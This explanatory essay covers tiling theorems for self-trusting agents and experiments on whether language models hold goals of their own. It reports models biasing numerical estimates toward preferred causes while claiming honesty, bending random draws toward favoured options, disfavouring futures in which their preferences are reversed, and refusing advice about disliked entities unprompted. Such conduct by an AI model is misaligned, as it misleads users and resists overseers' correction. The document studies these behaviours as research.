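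Agents could also rely on estimates instead of proofs. Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* discusses a system that estimates quantities from incomplete arguments and revises its estimates when it finds better ones. If such a system learned that a good argument for a large estimate existed, it could raise its estimate without seeing the argument. The paper suggests, but does not prove, that such a system could trust itself. Even if it could, its revisable estimates would give less assurance than the proofs Yudkowsky wanted.

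### Demski on agents that trust themselves

Armstrong removed an obstacle but did not show that any probabilistic agent tiles. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches several tiling theorems for such agents. In the paper, one agent trusts another, or its own later self, if it would not prefer to modify that agent given the chance.

Their agents use updateless decision theory, which chooses the action an agent would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, an agent that would pay on heads can expect to gain 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. A causal decision theorist that sees heads will refuse to pay, so it would want to rewrite itself before the toss, as it did with Newcomb's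 problem. An updateless agent pays without rewriting itself.

In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a complete policy, a response to every possible observation, in a single calculation. Demski and colleagues assume that the world is fair, meaning that a policy's expected utility depends only on the outward behaviour it produces. Any policy that includes self-modification then has the same expected utility as another that produces the same behaviour without it. The agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself, though it may be indifferent. The researchers find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes all its decisions at once, so it never has to trust a later self whose choices it cannot predict.

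A more realistic version chooses one action at a time, but it may fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent has to press a red or a green button on two occasions and cannot remember the first press. It gets $10 for pressing green twice, $5 for pressing red twice, and nothing for one of each. If it thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that it presses red on the other occasion, pressing red is worth an expected 0.8 × $5 = $4 and pressing green 0.2 × $10 = $2, so it presses red. It would earn more by rewriting itself into an agent that always presses green. Any tiling theorem for this version has to exclude such cases.

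The main theorem applies to an agent that knows its later choices will follow its decision rule, but not what those choices will be. Each modification can change the agent's response to only one observation and cannot force further modifications. Under these and a few other assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

The most demanding assumption is that the agent values "I will choose the best action" at least as highly as the best action itself, before it knows which action that is. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* works out what happens if the agent's estimate is too low. If it is two paperclips too low, the agent might modify itself for an expected gain of up to two paperclips. The agent would become reliably stable only if its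 errors shrank towards zero across all the modifications open to it as it learned.

These theorems also assume that the utility function stays fixed and defined. The modifications they allow force the agent to take particular actions, and the agent always knows how to value the results. The theorems therefore do not apply to an agent whose new ontology leaves its utility function undefined. One commenter on the tiling draft ran into the same problem when he proposed locking an AI's goal into code it could not change. He noticed that the goal would make sense only given certain beliefs, which could still change.

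Demski is now trying to make the results more realistic. In *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025), he describes Garrabrant's suggestion that communication between instances of an agent might improve the theorems. According to *Abram Demski*, a page from the research training programme MATS, he is also modelling trust between agents with limited time to think. One agent represents human scientific and philosophical progress, the other represents progress by AI, and he asks when the first should trust the second.

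### Systems whose goals are not formulas

None of this work yet applies directly to trained systems. De Blanc's method requires tables of states and a utility for each state, and the CoinRun agent, which learned to run right, has neither. An engineer could look for a map between the internal features of an old network and those of its replacement, but the map could fit well overall and still lose the one feature that the agent's behaviour depended on, as in the painting example.

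Löb's theorem does not prevent such a system from approving a successor, because the system does not act on proofs and has no sentence G to prove. For similar reasons, a critic commenting on the tiling draft doubted that the work would help anyone build safe AI. He said that a chess program that adjusts its play according to which settings win more games is also a self-improving machine, and that there might be ten billion other models of AI as likely to be relevant. Yudkowsky answered that research has to start somewhere, and that a precise model at least lets researchers identify what it leaves out. MATS says that Demski's work, if it goes well, would yield relevant advice for engineering language models.

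Without proofs, a builder has to rely on tests. A successor to the CoinRun agent whose only goal was to move right would pass every test in which the coin was beside the end wall. A machine that used such tests to choose its own successor could pick one with the wrong goal, however much weight it gave to passing on its own.

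## Whether today's language models have goals of their own

Researchers cannot read a language model's goals, if it has any, directly, so they infer them from what the model chooses when asked and from how it behaves. These two kinds of evidence often support different conclusions. When researchers ask a model which of two outcomes it prefers, its answers form a consistent ranking. But the ranking may not affect how well the model does a task, even when one of those outcomes depends on the quality of its work.

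### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They asked each model which state of the world it would prefer and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". They presented each pair in both orders, in case a model favoured whichever option came first, and recorded how often it picked each outcome.

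They then fitted what statisticians call a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of each outcome varies from one question to the next along a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of picking x over y is:

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability, so 0 becomes 0.5, 1 becomes 0.84 and 2 becomes 0.98. Suppose three outcomes have means of 2, 1 and 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, so the difference between any two has a standard deviation of 1. The language model should then pick the first over the second, and the second over the third, 84 per cent of the time, and the first over the third 98 per cent of the time. If it kept the first two preferences but usually picked the third outcome over the first, no set of means would fit its choices. Accurate predictions therefore indicate that its preferences are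 coherent.

Larger models fitted a utility function better and answered more decisively. For the largest ones, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1 per cent of randomly chosen triples of outcomes. The value larger models gave a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its possible results, as the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time.

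No developer would have asked for some of these rankings. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Larger models also tended to choose against futures in which their own preferences had been reversed. Mazeika and colleagues do not conclude that models actively resist such changes, but in some other tests models have acted to keep values they acquired in training.

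Thornley's work on incomplete preferences makes a weakness in this method easy to see. A model that must answer "A" or "B" cannot decline to rank two outcomes, and the fitting procedure gives every outcome a mean whether or not the model would rank them. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) likewise object in *Mind the Gap* that forced binary choices do not isolate a model's genuine preferences.

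A utility function can fit a model's choices well without identifying its terminal goals. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models valued some situations according to what they were likely to lead to, so a model may assign high utility to something that is only a means. A model might also rank outcomes consistently without wanting any of them, since its answers may only reflect which outcomes people think are better.

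### Offering a preferred outcome as a prize

A model that wants an outcome should presumably work harder when its work can bring that outcome about. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested this on seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus.

Zhou and Ackerman first fitted utilities to each model's choices in four areas: saving people of various religions, saving people of various countries, saving animals of various species, and government policies. The utilities' mean accuracy in predicting choices left out of the fitting was 0.944. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the experiment, reports that most of the preferences were sensible, such as saving more lives over fewer and elephants over cockroaches, but that others were disturbing, such as valuing atheists and Muslims much more than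 Christians.

Each model then wrote persuasive essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese into English. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each comparison, the model did the same task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and once for an outcome from the bottom third. There were 75 comparisons for each combination of model, task and area, which made 8,400 pairs across seven models, four tasks and four areas.

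Three other language models judged each pair of texts without seeing the promised outcomes. They saw each pair in both orders, and the majority decided which text was better. If the models that wrote the texts worked harder for outcomes they preferred, the texts written for those outcomes should have won clearly more than half the time. Excluding ties, they won 51.2 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent interval that includes 50.

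Zhou and Ackerman used the same tasks and judging procedure to find out whether anything else could change the quality of the work:

| First prompt | Second prompt | Wins for the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6 |
| Urges the model to do its best | Same prize, no urging | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8 |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7 |
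| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3 |

Direct urging produced a clear improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task, so the models could write better and the judges could tell when they did. A preferred outcome produced a clear improvement in none of the 28. Urging also measurably changed the texts, for example by making the reports longer and the essays more coherent.

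Several further checks make the null result more convincing. A larger difference in utility between the two outcomes did not make the preferred one more likely to win. The prospect of saving 1,000 people produced no better work than a competition with no stated prize. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference. Urging the models had easily improved their work over the ordinary prompt, so they had not already been doing their best, yet preferred outcomes produced no improvement over that prompt.

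The harmful-outcome result is harder to interpret because Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained models to reject. They removed outright refusals before judging, but the remaining texts were still worse than those written for no cause. The outcome a task would serve can therefore affect how well a model performs it, although the models' own rankings did not predict this effect.

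One possible reason is that the main comparison contained few outcomes that a model would want to prevent. In three of the four areas, even the less preferred outcome saved some people or animals. A person who would refuse to write a good essay for a terrorist group might take equal care over essays for giant pandas and for a less popular animal. Researchers could test this explanation by including harmful causes in the choices used to fit the utilities, setting the utility of "nothing happens" to zero, and checking whether the model's work gets worse as utility falls below zero.

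The models may also not have believed that the sponsor was real. Urging would still work on a model that thought the competition was fictional, because urging does not depend on a real prize. But then the preferences the models expressed in the survey are no better evidence of a goal, since the survey's outcomes were hypothetical too.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices in a survey are not evidence of desires that motivate a model elsewhere. This conclusion is fair for the models and tasks they tested, but they left out the newest frontier models because of the cost.

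### Advice, refusals and accuracy

Preferences predict some kinds of behaviour much better than others. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly et al., 2026) measured how five frontier models ranked 72 entities that a user might donate to. When asked in separate conversations which of two entities a user should give money to, the models gave advice that matched their rankings almost perfectly, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98.

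This is weaker evidence of a goal than it looks, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I give to?" are very similar questions. A model could answer both from the same stored opinion without having any goal about where the money went. More interestingly, all five models were more likely to refuse to give donation advice about entities they ranked low, though nobody had told them to act on their preferences.

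Slama and colleagues also told the models that correct answers to reading questions would win money for one of the entities. Two models answered slightly more accurately for entities they preferred, one showed the opposite pattern, and two showed no clear relationship. In the model with the strongest effect, accuracy rose from 88.9 per cent for the least preferred entities to 89.5 per cent for the most preferred, a difference too small for a user to notice.

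They found no effect on longer tasks that required web searches or breaking into practice computer systems, but they used only ten entities and say they could have missed a small effect. They also kept the models' reasoning to a minimum. One of their suggested explanations is that training to be helpful overrides whatever preferences a model has. Another is that the preferences are only learned associations, which can produce a stable ranking but not much action.

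### Trading points for survival

A model might care more about its own future than about charities. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) had eight models play a game in which picking 1, 2 or 3 earned that many points. In five versions, picking 3 also brought a penalty on a scale from 0 to 10, such as shutdown, deletion or a loss of computing capacity. In a sixth version, picking 2 earned the model free time.

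An agent that wants both points and survival should give up a point once the threat is serious enough. Mikaelson and colleagues classified only five of the 48 combinations of model and version (10.4 per cent) as coherent trade-offs, and found no trade-off in 26 (54.2 per cent). Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the coherent cases, accepted the lower levels of the deletion threat and switched to a safer number about halfway up the scale.

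A model that shows no trade-off can still be coherent. The prompt told the models that their goal was to maximise points, and a model that picks 3 at every level of threat is consistent, with a utility function that gives the threat no weight. The stronger evidence against stable preferences is that in nearly half of the combinations, the model's choices changed erratically as the threat grew, so that it might avoid a moderate penalty and accept a worse one.

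*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025) found closer agreement between models' stated preferences and their behavior, measured by where they went in a virtual environment and which conversation topics they selected there. The two correlated reliably, though more strongly in some models and conditions than in others.

Selecting a topic is close to stating a preference for it, so part of this agreement is unsurprising. The agreement is weaker in games with other players. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses preferences fitted to models' answers to direct questions to predict what they do in a game's final round, where they have no later rounds to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model itself earned.

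### Value leakage in frontier models

The best evidence that preferences do affect behaviour comes from more capable models than Zhou and Ackerman tested. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate was above a threshold, and to a bad one otherwise. In half the trials, the researchers swapped the causes. The threshold was the model's median estimate when no bet was mentioned, so an unbiased model would send the money to the good cause half the time.

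Estimates from Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro crossed the threshold about 90 per cent of the time, and those from GPT-5.6 about 58 per cent. Claude models often revised their figures until the estimate crossed it, while repeating in their reasoning that they were giving an honest answer. The bias was at or near its strongest even when the stakes were not moral and the estimate determined only whether the user and a friend had to run 200 metres naked.

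A second experiment comes closer to showing a model pursuing an end by different means. Betley and colleagues asked models to choose at random between two leisure activities for a group of friends. GPT-5.5 tended to choose activities that it had rated highly elsewhere, with a correlation of 0.82. When it could use a clock to get random digits, the correlation fell only to 0.53, because it often decided what the digits meant after seeing them. Claude Opus 4.7 had rated climbing a mountain far above going to a nightclub. When the number was even, it assigned even numbers to the mountain, but it used a different rule when that one would have selected the nightclub.

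With a simulated coin, GPT-5.5's correlation fell to 0.14. The obvious rule, heads for the first option and tails for the second, left little room for interpretation, and GPT-5.5 mostly accepted the result. Whatever favoured the preferred activity could therefore affect how the model applied a vague rule, but it seldom led the model to break a clear one. The models may also have been choosing what they thought was best for the friends. Ratings of what would benefit the user usually predicted the choices less well than the models' own preferences did, but the two sets of ratings were too similar for Betley and colleagues to rule out this explanation.

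In an exploratory test, models were asked to send bitcoin to various recipients using a tool that always failed. The models tried more often for recipients they said they liked. The correlation between stated liking and number of attempts was 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This looks like the link between preference and effort that Zhou and Ackerman failed to find.

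The two results may both be right, because the experiments differed in several ways. Retrying a transfer directly serves the outcome, whereas writing a better essay only improves the chance of winning a competition. The recipients also included some that the models disliked, such as certain political organisations, while most of Zhou and Ackerman's outcomes were good. The experiments also used different models. Alternatively, a model might abandon a payment to an unpopular recipient because the request looks suspicious, which would produce the same correlation even if the model had no wish for popular recipients to have the money. Running both experiments on the same models, with the same outcomes, would show which of these differences matters.

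### Goal drift

All these experiments test for preferences that were not in the model's instructions. Researchers can also give a model a goal and see how long it keeps to it. An agent's gradual departure from an assigned goal over a long task is called goal drift.

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Rauno Arike and colleagues assigned goals to agents in a simulated stock-trading business and then exposed them to competing demands. Every model they tested drifted from its goal to some degree, though the best agent, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) in the hardest setting. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns already in the text, such as a run of earlier actions that served another aim.

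This is more like driving the usual way to work and forgetting an errand than like reconsidering a goal and giving it up. The models in that study are now several generations old, so its figures are a poor guide to current systems. The study also cannot show that a model has goals of its own, because an agent that never drifted might just be very good at following instructions. Persistence is better evidence when nobody has asked for it, and in Betley and colleagues' transfer task the user had asked for every payment equally.

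### Language agents and prompted roles

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* that language agents already have desires according to many leading theories of desire. A language agent combines a language model with a program that stores observations, goals and plans as ordinary sentences and feeds them back to the model when it is time to act. One of their examples is a simulated town whose characters are language agents. A character called Isabella started with the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party, then invited her neighbours and decorated a café.

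On one family of theories, desiring something means being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Isabella has such dispositions. Other theories require an internal representation of the outcome that causes planning and action in the right way, as the stored sentence about the party does. On a view like Dennett's, she wants to hold the party because attributing that desire to her is a good way to predict what she will do. None of these theories requires her to feel anything. Schroeder's theory is a harder case because it ties desire to a learning signal, and the underlying model learns nothing from the party while its weights stay fixed.

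Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini attribute Isabella's desire for a party to the whole agent, including its memory and the program around the model. One objection is that the desire belongs to a prompted role and not to the model. The same model can play every character in the town, including one who hates parties, and an engineer can change what Isabella wants by editing a sentence. But the robot arm's goal is just as easy to change, and the arm still pursues it. The objection is much stronger against the inference from Isabella's behaviour that the language model itself wants a party.

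A language model might have preferences that stay the same beneath its roles, much as an actor who plays a murderer has desires of his own that explain why he took the part. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* examines the internal activity of two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, while they choose between tasks. It identifies a direction in this activity that tracks the model's preferences as they change with the prompt. According to MATS, the same direction can be used to predict and steer the choices of very different personas, even an evil one whose preferences tend to be the reverse of the helpful assistant's.

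The personas seem to share a way of representing preferences, but not the preferences themselves. The shared representation resembles the arm's planner, which works with any photograph, and it is not evidence of a hidden actor with stable aims. Still, post-training gives a model a default role, and most of the experiments described here measured that role's preferences. If a disposition persists in nearly every conversation without anyone asking for it, its belonging to a role is a weak reason to deny that it is the system's own.

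### What the five positions conclude

Someone who thinks goals are brute facts of design will look for a mechanism that guides planning and competes with other motives. A high utility in a survey is not such a mechanism, so the null result does not count against her view. Isabella's stored sentence is a much better candidate. The models that reinterpreted clock readings may also have such a mechanism, because they found different routes to the same result, although that result may have been the friends' welfare.

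The results are harder to reconcile with the view that a goal summarises consistent choices. A single utility function predicts a model's survey answers very well but doesn't predict the quality of its essays at all. A defender of the view could restrict the function to the survey, but then it would describe how the model answers questions, not what it pursues. If she also counted effort as a choice, no simple utility function would cover both the model's answers and its effort. Dennett's test gives a mixed result, since attributing a preference to a model helps us predict its advice but not its translations.

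This patchiness would be expected if goals are products of training. Post-training rewards good essays regardless of their purpose and discourages help with harmful causes, so urging and harmful outcomes change the essays, while a preferred charity does not. Betley and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning may struggle to remove value leakage because no single answer reveals it. A trainer who sees one estimate of giraffe spots cannot tell whether the bet affected it. However, the training explanation could have accommodated other results almost as easily. If the promised outcomes had improved the essays, one could have attributed that to training on human writing, in which people work harder for causes they care about.

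People who think goals depend on feeling or bodily need can accept all the findings, since they would expect a model with no stake in an outcome to make little effort for it. Zhou and Ackerman suggest that these models may also lack good and bad feelings, because the preferences that motivate people come with such feelings. But visible effort is weak evidence of feeling either way, since a person can care deeply about a cause and write no better for it, and a program could retry a payment a thousand times without feeling anything.

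None of the experiments tested whether a model gives up a goal because it sees that the goal is not worth pursuing, so they provide little evidence about the view that goals are answerable to reason. The giraffe estimates do count against an optimistic version of that view, because the models correctly reasoned that they should give an honest estimate and ignore the bet, but their answers did not follow that reasoning. Totschnig could reply that these systems do not yet understand themselves well enough to notice the conflict.

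### An experiment that could divide them

Researchers could separate several of these positions by giving two copies of one model the same preference in different ways. They would train the first copy only on survey questions, to consistently choose outcomes in which an obscure charity received money. They would train the second only on simulated office work, rewarding it whenever it found a way to send the charity money, and never ask it to state a preference. They would then give both copies new surveys, essay competitions with a donation to the charity as the prize, and office tasks in which every familiar way of sending money was blocked.

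If a coherent ranking is enough to give a model a goal, the first copy should work for the charity and find new ways to benefit it. If training produces only the behaviour it rewards, the first copy should favour the charity mainly in surveys, and the second mainly at work. If one mechanism guides the second copy's planning, altering it should redirect the copy's work in all the office tasks at once, including the unfamiliar ones, whereas separate habits would each need their own change.

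Researchers could test whether the second copy changes its goal in response to reasons by giving it a sound argument that the charity's receiving money has no value in itself, and an unsound argument that people find equally persuasive. If the copy gave up the goal whichever argument it was given, that would suggest it is merely suggestible. Some evidence that it responds to reasons would be its giving up the goal only after the sound argument. The researchers would have to avoid telling the copy that the charity was fraudulent, because if it gave up the goal then, that would show only that it had wanted the money to do good.

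The experiment would not settle whether a goal requires feeling, because someone who thinks it does could still deny that either copy had one.
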